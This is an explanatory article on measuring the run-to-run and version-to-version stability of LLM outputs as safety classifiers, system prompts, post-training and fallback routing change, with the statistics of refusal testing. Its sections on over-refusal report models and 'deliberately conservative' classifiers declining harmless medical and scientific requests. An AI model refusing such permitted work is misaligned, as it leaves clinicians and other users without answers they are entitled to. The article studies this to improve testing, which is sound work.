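# Measuring the stability of AI outputs when the alignment layer changes

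## What the alignment layer is, and two ways outputs can vary

The stability of an AI system's outputs is the degree to which the same request gets the same result each time. Two things disturb it in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. First, an LLM picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers even when the system hasn't changed. Second, developers keep adjusting the alignment layer, which is everything that shapes or filters a model's outputs for safety and policy. Both matter most where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a hospital may test a chatbot on dosing questions in June and find in August that the product, under the same name, declines some it used to answer. Distinguishing such a change from random variation is a measurement problem, and solving it starts with understanding how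 an LLM generates text.

### Sampling, temperature and seed

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Early draws strongly affect the rest of the answer, since one that opens with "Sorry" usually becomes a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" usually doesn't.

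Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a reply has only two possible openings, and at $T=1$ the refusing one has probability 0.70. At $T=0.5$ that probability rises to about 0.84, and at $T=2$ it falls to about 0.60. As $T$ approaches 0, the system always picks the more likely opening, which here is the refusal. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones up to a total probability of p.

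Real refusals look something like this toy case. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined models that were refusing harmless requests and found that tokens for a normal reply were still among the candidates for the next token, but the models systematically failed to select them. A normal reply was therefore possible but unlikely, and how often repeating the request would produce one depends on its probability and on the temperature.

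A random seed is the starting number for the routine's random draws. Reusing a seed should reproduce the same draws, and at temperature zero there are no random draws. In practice, neither setting guarantees identical outputs. In *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatability and marks the seed setting as deprecated. The page directs users to a "system fingerprint" returned with each answer. According to an OpenAI guide, the fingerprint identifies the current combination of model weights (the learned numbers inside the model), infrastructure and configuration. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a similar warning about temperature zero. Part of the reason is that computers round numbers,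 and the order of operations on shared hardware can vary with load. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

Testers are also losing these controls. Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature but 1.0. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, setting temperature, top-p or top-k can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. This makes standard advice harder to follow. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend using the temperature setting to minimise randomness, holding it constant across runs, and fixing the seed where the system supports one. On the newest Claude models, testers can follow only their other recommendations, to run each case repeatedly and compare models on the same cases.

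### The parts of the alignment layer

The alignment layer has four parts: post-training, the system prompt, safety classifiers, and routing to a fallback model. Only post-training changes the weights. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting refusal errors, similarly distinguishes training-time methods, which update a model's parameters, from inference-time methods, which leave them unchanged and intervene once a prompt arrives.

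After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples and feedback that show how it should behave, including what it should decline. This stage, called post-training, seems to set a model's basic character. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusals, found that models resembled others in their own family more than models from other families, even across generations and sizes, and attributed this to post-training more than to scale. Because the comparison is observational and models in a family often share training data and design as well as post-training, the audit suggests the cause but can't isolate it.

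The system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Editing it can change which requests a model refuses without changing the model's weights. Qi and colleagues used this effect to build a method that compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt, then uses the difference to make refusal more or less likely, depending on the request. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

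A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks, flags or reroutes them. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, describe automated checks on every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, covering offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. They call the safeguards "deliberately conservative". Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five categories of refusal and acknowledges for four of them that legitimate work can trigger the classifier. The classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through, leaving the tester with an incomplete answer to label.

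Routing determines whether a flagged request is refused or sent to a fallback model, usually a less capable one, depending on the category and the settings. OpenAI uses a form of routing in ChatGPT, so one conversation can contain responses from two models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system may switch models mid-chat when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, and that it decides message by message.

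For about an hour after a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's service sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. It identifies the conversation by a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its opening content. If the first run of a repeated test falls back, an identical prompt sent a few minutes later could therefore be treated as the same conversation. The second run would then follow the same route as the first and give the tester no new information about the classifier.

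Testers need to know which model answered before they can measure anything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on early independent tests of Fable 5, reported that even professional testers couldn't easily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. Anthropic's interface does name the model in each response, and Inspect, the testing tool of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records it for every answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

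### What can change without a new name

A system can change while its model name stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given model ID, the exact string a programmer sends, stay the same for the life of that ID. The guarantee doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which can all change. Anthropic names such an update as the most likely cause when a previously stable ID starts to behave differently. Fable 5's fallback model has also changed. Early testers' flagged prompts went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August 2026 flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5.

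Other names are even less fixed, because the model they refer to can change. Some older Claude models have an alias, a shorter name that points to the most recent dated snapshot. OpenAI's "chat-latest" works the same way, and OpenAI pointed it to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026. In ChatGPT, even a model's post-training can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, and a revised system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026.

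Outputs may also depend on the account. Anthropic says its work on reducing false alarms in Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 includes "a range of account trust signals", so two customers could get different treatment for the same words on the same day.

The sensible unit for testing is therefore a version, meaning one fixed state of the whole system, including the alignment layer, whatever the developer calls it. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to specify a locked model version and to send each case as a fresh, single-turn request. This is good advice, but on a service like Anthropic's, locking the model ID doesn't lock the classifiers or the router, so testers who want to know about those have to keep testing.

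### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request. Under-refusal means answering a request that the model should decline under its policy. A safety update can worsen either, because adjusting a filter to reduce one error tends to increase the other.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates this with a diagram that runs from clearly benign requests to clearly harmful ones, with the classifier's boundary in between. At launch Anthropic placed the boundary far towards the benign end, which created a safety margin of blocked requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier to move the boundary towards the harmful end, and in its own testing biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. That figure covers only one kind of error. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally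 trigger" on harmful and dual-use content (material with both beneficial and dangerous applications), but the announcement gives no rate for harmful requests that get through, so a user can't tell from it whether under-refusal rose, fell or stayed the same.

Post-training has a version of the same problem, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested in a controlled experiment. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on growing sets of safety examples and tested it on harmless prompts, including a set from the XSTest benchmark that only sound dangerous. When the examples contained bare refusal statements, the model complied with 48% of the XSTest prompts after 256 examples, 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. Compliance with harmful prompts was already only 2 or 3% with the smallest set, so the extra training mostly increased over-refusal. The content of the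 examples made a large difference. When they gave only a rationale, compliance on the same harmless prompts stayed between 71% and 75% from 256 to 1,024 examples. The experiment shows that more safety data, by itself, can make a model worse at its legitimate work, though how far this carries over to much larger commercial models is an open question.

Updates can also reduce refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, found that newer GPT and Claude models produced substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. Its harm scale put refusals in the lowest category, so a model could score well largely by refusing. The study therefore treats refusal rates as necessary for interpreting harm ratings.

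Testers have to decide how to label ambiguous outputs before they count anything, since a change of labelling halfway through looks exactly like a change in the system. For example, Anthropic intends Fable 5 to withhold its help from professional virology and drug development because of their dual-use risk, so what a virologist with an honest project sees as over-refusal is, to Anthropic, the policy working as written. A competent answer from a fallback model is also hard to label. It is neither a refusal nor the answer the customer asked for, so a test that allows only "answered" and "refused" will mislabel it.

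### How chance hides and imitates change

A run is one execution of one prompt on one fixed system. A flip is a prompt whose outcome differs between two runs or two versions. Run-to-run variation produces flips even when the developer changes nothing, and simple arithmetic gives the expected number.

Suppose a system refuses each of 100 legitimate prompts 30% of the time, and the set is run once on Monday and once on Tuesday with nothing changed. The chance that a given prompt's outcome flips is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so about 42 of the 100 outcomes will differ. If the developer had announced a safety update on Monday night, those flips would have looked like strong evidence against it, even though they were due to chance.

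Chance can also hide a real change. Suppose the update did raise the refusal probability of one of these prompts from 30% to 50%. With one run before and one after, the two outcomes will match half the time, so the tester sees no change. In another 15% of cases, the first run is a refusal and the second an answer, which makes refusals appear to have become less likely. The pair of runs points in the right direction in only the remaining 35%. Testers therefore need repeated runs and a same-version baseline, which is the amount of flipping that appears when they compare a version with itself. Formal tests for a change between versions build on that comparison.

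Using overall rates doesn't remove the difficulty. The invented results below are for six legitimate requests. Each cell shows an outcome that was the same across many repeated runs, so any differences between cells aren't due to chance.

| Request | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol dose for a 12 kg child | Answers | Refuses |
| How laboratories weaken a virus for a vaccine | Refuses | Answers |
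| Meaning of a high potassium result | Answers | Answers |
| When banks must report cash deposits | Refuses | Answers |
| Risks of taking aspirin with warfarin | Answers | Refuses |
| How compound interest works | Answers | Answers |
| **Over-refusals** | **2 of 6** | **2 of 6** |

Both versions have the same failure rate, so a dashboard that tracked only the rate would show no change, even though the outcomes of four of the six requests have flipped. A bank or a vaccine laboratory would welcome version B, but a children's clinic has lost an answer it depended on. For the clinic, this is a regression (a worsening from one version to the next), and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison will reveal it.

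### Stability and correctness

Stability is not a virtue on its own, because a system that gives the same wrong dose on every run is perfectly stable. Lowering the temperature can even produce such a system. If a model at temperature 1 answers a one-word question correctly with probability 0.4 and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, then at temperature 0 it will give the wrong answer practically always. In use, this consistent error may be more dangerous than an intermittent one, because a doctor who asks again for reassurance will see the same wrong answer and be reassured.

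Average accuracy has the opposite limitation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that it measures capability but not whether a system will perform dependably under stated conditions over a stated period. For them, reliability also requires more than matching outputs. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, but they consider a system reliable when it detects a gap in the support for its answer and passes the case to a human. A system that consistently refuses a request may therefore be behaving correctly or making a serious error, depending on the request.

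Some tests score both properties together. OpenAI's "4/4 reliability" evaluation, used for its o3-pro model in June 2025, counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. A system that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly has the same average accuracy as one with an independent 90% chance on every attempt at every question. On the four-attempt test, however, the first scores 90% and the second about 66%. Any score applies to the configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues hold that a change of prompt, policy, model or tool can invalidate the earlier evidence, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects.

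## Theory: measuring agreement across repeated runs

Testers who rerun a prompt on an unchanged system are estimating the probability $p$ that a run fails. A failure is any outcome they choose to count, such as refusing to answer a legitimate dosing question. If $c$ of $K$ runs fail, the natural estimate is $\hat p = c/K$. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows this approach from stress tests of electronics and treats each run as an independent trial with the same chance of failure.

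Small numbers of runs give rough estimates. Four refusals in 20 runs give an estimated refusal probability of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. The definition of failure can matter as much as the number of runs. When Broadwater compared two models under three definitions, one model's failure rate was 2.5 to 11 times the other's, depending on the definition.

Independence is also an approximation. Broadwater warns that shared server conditions can correlate the runs, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small. Anthropic's temporary routing of flagged conversations to a fallback model is another source of correlation. For agents, which are systems that take actions as well as write text, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the practical condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run cancels a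 booking, the second run faces a different task.

### Flip rate and the Safety Stability Index

With two possible outcomes, the chance that two runs disagree is $2p(1-p)$. Flip rates in the literature often cover more than two runs. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, counts a prompt as flipping if at least one response in the whole set gets a different label from the others, and reports the percentage of prompts that flip. For $K$ independent runs, the chance of this is

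$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K,$$

which grows with $K$. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of flipping in two runs, 23% in five and 64% in twenty. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable, and a tester can make any slightly variable system look unstable by running it long enough. The share of *pairs* of runs that disagree, $2c(K-c)/[K(K-1)]$, doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is $2p(1-p)$ for any $K$.

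Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) measures how large the majority is. Each of a prompt's 20 responses gets one of three labels (refuse, partial or comply), and the index is the share held by the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{20}.$$

A prompt with 15 refusals, three partial answers and two full ones scores 0.75. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. The 20 responses come from four temperatures with five seeds each, so the index combines chance variation with the effect of changing the temperature. For a product that always runs at one temperature, the score Larsen calculates separately at each temperature, from five seeds, is more relevant.

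The five-seed and 20-response versions have different baselines, however. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to produce a refusal or compliance, so the true majority share is 0.5. One label will nearly always come out ahead by chance, which raises the expected score to 0.69 with five runs and 0.59 with twenty. Fewer runs also lower the flip rate, so they make a system look steadier by both measures.

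### Requiring every run to succeed

Some uses need every run to succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for these uses. It is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. For one prompt with independent runs, it equals $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a run fails. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which is $1-p^k$ under the same conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a system can do and pass@k as an optimistic one.

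The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on who is retrying. A doctor whose question is wrongly refused can ask again and needs only one answer, so pass@k measures the doctor's chance of getting it. Someone who keeps resubmitting a dangerous request also needs only one answer, so a tester measuring under-refusal should define success as a refusal and use pass^k, which requires all k runs to succeed.

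If $s$ of $n$ runs succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass}^k} = \binom{s}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten, and only one of them contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which takes the estimate too literally. An agent with a true success rate of 80% succeeds eight times running about 17% of the time. The estimator does average 17% if the ten-run test is repeated many times, but any single test can yield only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. It works as an average over many tasks and says very little about one.

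*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the simpler estimate $(s/n)^k$ to avoid the zeros that appear whenever a task has fewer than $k$ successes. That estimate is biased upwards, averaging about 29% in the ten-run example, against the true 17%. Running each prompt many more times than $k$ reduces both problems.

Another error is to raise the average success rate of a whole test set to the power $k$. This gives the correct pass^k only if every prompt has the same success rate, and the four-attempt scores of 90% and 66% for two systems with equal accuracy showed how far off it can be. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a measured pass^k well above the power of the average as a sign that the runs have something in common, such as a prompt template, a cache or the difficulty of the task. Testers should look for this common factor before treating the runs as independent.

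### Outcome consistency and its bias

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure that is independent of how often an agent succeeds. Their outcome consistency is the mean over all tasks of

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. If we use the true $p$ instead of the estimate, the score equals one minus twice the probability that two runs disagree, so it is the pairwise flip rate on a different scale.

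The estimate causes trouble when $K$ is small. Because $\hat p$ scatters around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/K$, and squaring turns scatter in either direction into apparent consistency, the expected score is

$$E\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. A prompt with two equally likely outcomes should score 0, but five runs can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which score 1, 0.36 and 0.04. These splits have probabilities of 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16, so the expected score is 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues state that their definition uses the biased sample variance. They have also corrected the calculation once, and they thank four readers for spotting the mistake in an earlier version.

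How much harm does the bias do? If $C$ is the true consistency, the expected score is $C + (1-C)/K$, or $0.2 + 0.8C$ with five runs. Every system moves up the same straight line, so the bias doesn't change the expected ranking of systems tested with the same number of runs. It does shrink the gaps between them by a fifth, and it makes scores from five runs look better than scores from twenty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use an unbiased estimate of the run-to-run variance that supplies the remedy:

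$$1 - 4\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

With this version, the coin-flip prompt averages 0. A single prompt can now score below 0 (a 3–2 split gives −0.2), so only the average over many prompts is meaningful.

The table gives the true values of these measures for a prompt with two possible outcomes and independent runs.

| Failure probability | Two runs disagree | Any flip in 20 runs | Majority share | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
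|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 99% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 18% | 88% | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 42% | 99.9% | 70% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| 90% | 18% | 88% | 90% | 0.001% | 0.64 |

A prompt that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time score the same on every measure except pass^5. The other measures capture only agreement, so a tester should always report them alongside the failure rate.

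### What counts as the same answer

All of these calculations assume a rule for when two outputs agree. Two answers to the paracetamol question for a 12 kg child might read "180 mg" and "7.5 ml of the 120 mg per 5 ml syrup", which are the same dose. A third answer, "1,800 mg", is nearly identical to the first as text, but that dose could poison the child. A test that labels outputs only as "answered" or "refused" would count all three as agreeing.

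Agreement in wording is the easiest kind to compute and the least informative. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* records the position of the first token at which two runs differ, which shows where they diverge but not whether the difference matters. Labels can hide differences between runs. In Larsen's most detailed study of one model, more than half of the prompts got the same label every time, though the text behind those labels could still vary.

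For agents, testers can compare actions. Yao and colleagues check the state of the database at the end of a conversation and whether the replies contained the required information, so two differently worded conversations that end in the same correct refund both succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps, by the mix of actions and by their order. For example, if one run looks up an order, checks the policy and issues a refund, and another checks the policy before looking up the order, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three steps, so the order scores 0.33. That difference might matter to an auditor, though probably not to the customer.

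### Repeating the question and rewording it

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability that also apply to LLMs. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured both with a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 game tokens. It presented the choice 50 times at each of eleven sure amounts, then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times".

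Repeating a question is in one respect a cleaner test of an LLM than of a person. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that memory and mood affect people's second answers, while each new conversation with a model is independent of the last. But agreement between runs generalises only to the same prompt and model, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the statistics of rating with LLMs. A hospital whose staff phrase a dosing question in a dozen ways also needs to test parallel forms, which are different wordings of the same question.

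Rewording an item may slightly change its meaning, in which case a different answer is reasonable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) dealt with this by giving the alternate forms to people too and using their consistency as a baseline. Testers also have to run each wording more than once to separate the effect of the wording from run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran every reworded item only once, so it treats its estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

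Totals can be reproducible even when individual answers aren't. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models gave exactly the same answer to a repeated questionnaire item 70.5% of the time, yet their average scores on a different set of 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915. This averaging helps a developer who tracks an overall refusal rate, but not a nurse who asks a single question.

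### Rare failures

In high-stakes uses, even a small failure probability adds up. Broadwater multiplies it by the number of requests, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 failures in 100,000 requests, provided the requests resemble the tested ones. Short tests will usually miss failures this rare. The chance of seeing at least one in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 10% in ten runs and 63% in 100, so more than a third of 100-run tests will show no failures.

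A clean test still limits how high the rate can be. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the limit by finding the failure rate $U$ at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%, so that $(1-U)^n = 0.05$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\eta$, a tester therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

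runs without a failure. That is 299 for a limit of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same result: after $n$ clean runs, the upper limit is about $3/n$. Doctors face the same problem with complications that haven't yet occurred, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) traces the medical advice to report an upper bound in such cases back to the 1990s.

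If one run fails, the tester needs roughly 4,700 runs, rather than 2,995, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The tester also has to set the number of runs in advance, because anyone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 2,995 runs without one, even if the true rate is higher.

The meaning of the limit depends on which prompts the 3,000 runs use. Repeating one prompt gives an upper limit on that prompt's failure rate, while using 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic gives an upper limit on the average rate for that traffic. Running each of 100 prompts 30 times can miss failures that are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts in the traffic always fail and the rest never do. A random sample of 100 prompts will contain none of the bad ones 37% of the time, and the tester will then see 3,000 clean runs from a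 system whose failure rate is ten times the limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. For these two lower rates, a single failure would be more informative, favouring 0.1% by a factor of about 1.5.

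For the rarest failures, better prompts may be far more informative than additional ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive benchmark prompts that produce no failures, when those prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. However, the attack's success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

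### More prompts or more runs

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between adding prompts and repeating the ones already in the set. The answer depends on how the variance of the overall score divides into two parts. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-prompt variance, which measures how much failure probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, and let $\mu_w$ be the average within-prompt variance, the mean of $p(1-p)$. With $N$ prompts and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

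$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{K}\right).$$

Repeating prompts shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\mu_w = 1/6$. Running 100 prompts once each then gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Running each prompt four times reduces it to 3.5 points, and even unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 2.9. Running 400 different prompts once each reduces it to 2.5 points with the same number of runs as the four repetitions.

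Real test sets may gain less from repetition than this. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same pass-or-fail result all five times on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14%. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. A set of borderline requests would gain more because more of its outcome probabilities would be near 50%.

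New prompts often cost more than new runs, especially if a physician has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs when a prompt costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

If a prompt costs as much as 50 runs, this comes to ten runs per prompt in Miller's example and about four with the variances Zhou and colleagues measured. At least two runs per prompt are always necessary, because a single run can't separate the two kinds of variance.

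Treating all the runs as one large independent sample is a mistake. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, it made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99 problems alone. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that separate these two kinds of conclusion. According to Executive Gov's summary, the report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across a broader population of similar ones.

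If a clinic relies on 40 particular questions, only the results on those questions matter. The between-prompt term drops out and the variance becomes $\mu_w/(NK)$, which the clinic can reduce by adding runs. Adding questions would change the quantity being estimated.

Lowering the temperature to reduce the number of runs needed can increase the variance between prompts, which repetition can't reduce. In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, applied here to one-word true-or-false answers, temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4. More prompts won't remove disagreement between judges, the people or models that label outputs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when judges differ in how they rate particular systems, only additional judges reduce the resulting variance.

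When two versions answer the same prompts, much of the between-prompt variance cancels in the difference between their scores, because prompts that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the noise from repeated runs is then typically larger than the between-prompt variance that remains. Repeating runs therefore helps more when detecting a change between versions than when measuring a single version.

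## Theory: comparing two versions on the same prompts

Testers measure an update's effect by running the old and new versions on the same prompts and counting the prompts whose outcomes differ. This paired comparison works only if both versions face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison Jarmak had planned in which one programming system would receive modified files and the other the originals. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid, even though the tasks had the same names. In a test of refusals, the conversation history, settings and labelling rule must also match, except where the update itself changes them.

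### The paired table

In an example with invented numbers, we run 1,000 legitimate medical questions once on each version and count a refusal as a failure. Each question then has one of four combinations of outcomes, which are the cells of the paired table.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 920 | 15 (newly broken, $b$) |
| **Old version fails** | 25 (newly fixed, $c$) | 40 |

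The old version fails on 65 questions and the new one on 55, so the failure rate falls from 6.5% to 5.5%. With $N$ prompts, the change is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{15-25}{1000} = -1 \text{ percentage point.}$$

The 960 questions with matching outcomes cancel out of the difference, so only the 40 flips provide evidence about which version fails less often.

### McNemar's test

If both versions had the same underlying failure rate, a flipped prompt would be equally likely to be newly broken or newly fixed. The 40 flips would then behave like 40 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, calculates how often such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 25. The exact two-sided version is

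$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

which comes to 0.154. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 15% of the time, so the evidence that the update lowered the failure rate is weak. With 40 flips, the split would have to be at least 13 to 27 for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The exact test is more cautious than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The rate should have been close to 5%, but it averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact result. In the example this gives $0.154 - 0.037 = 0.117$. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it detects real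 differences more often. Testers should choose between the two before they see the data, because the results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In one of the medical studies that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, the exact test gave 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. An update that breaks 200 prompts and fixes 200 others gets a $p$ of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a change, even though it has altered the outcome of 400 prompts.

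### The size of the change

A confidence interval shows which changes are compatible with the data. For the change in failure rate, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

or 0.63 points in the example. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −2.2 to +0.2 points. The update may therefore have cut the failure rate by as much as 2.2 points or raised it slightly.

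Someone with only the two failure rates, 6.5% and 5.5%, would have to treat them as coming from separate samples, and the interval for the difference would run from −3.1 to +1.1 points. The paired interval is narrower because both versions fail on 40 of the same prompts, and pairing keeps those shared failures from adding to the uncertainty.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports a minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.8 points in the example. The minimum is much larger for small test sets. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points in the refusal rate, so a finding of "no significant change" from such a set does not rule out a serious loss of safety.

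### Non-inferiority

Treating a non-significant difference as proof that nothing changed is a common mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence was based on a failure to find a significant difference.

In a non-inferiority test, the tester chooses the largest acceptable worsening in advance, called the margin, and passes the update only if the data rule out a worsening of that size. This requires the upper end of the confidence interval to lie below the margin. In the example, the upper end is +0.2 points, so the update passes with a 1-point margin. The same update would have failed with the unpaired interval, which reached +1.1 points. With a 95% interval, an update whose true worsening is at least as large as the margin has at most about a 2.5% chance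 of passing.

*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test for paired data, which becomes McNemar's test when the non-inferiority margin is zero. It also considers pairs with one missing outcome. Discarding these pairs biases the estimate if the chance of a missing outcome depends on what that outcome would have been. This could easily happen when a safety classifier interrupts answers to risky questions, so testers should record an interrupted answer as a separate outcome.

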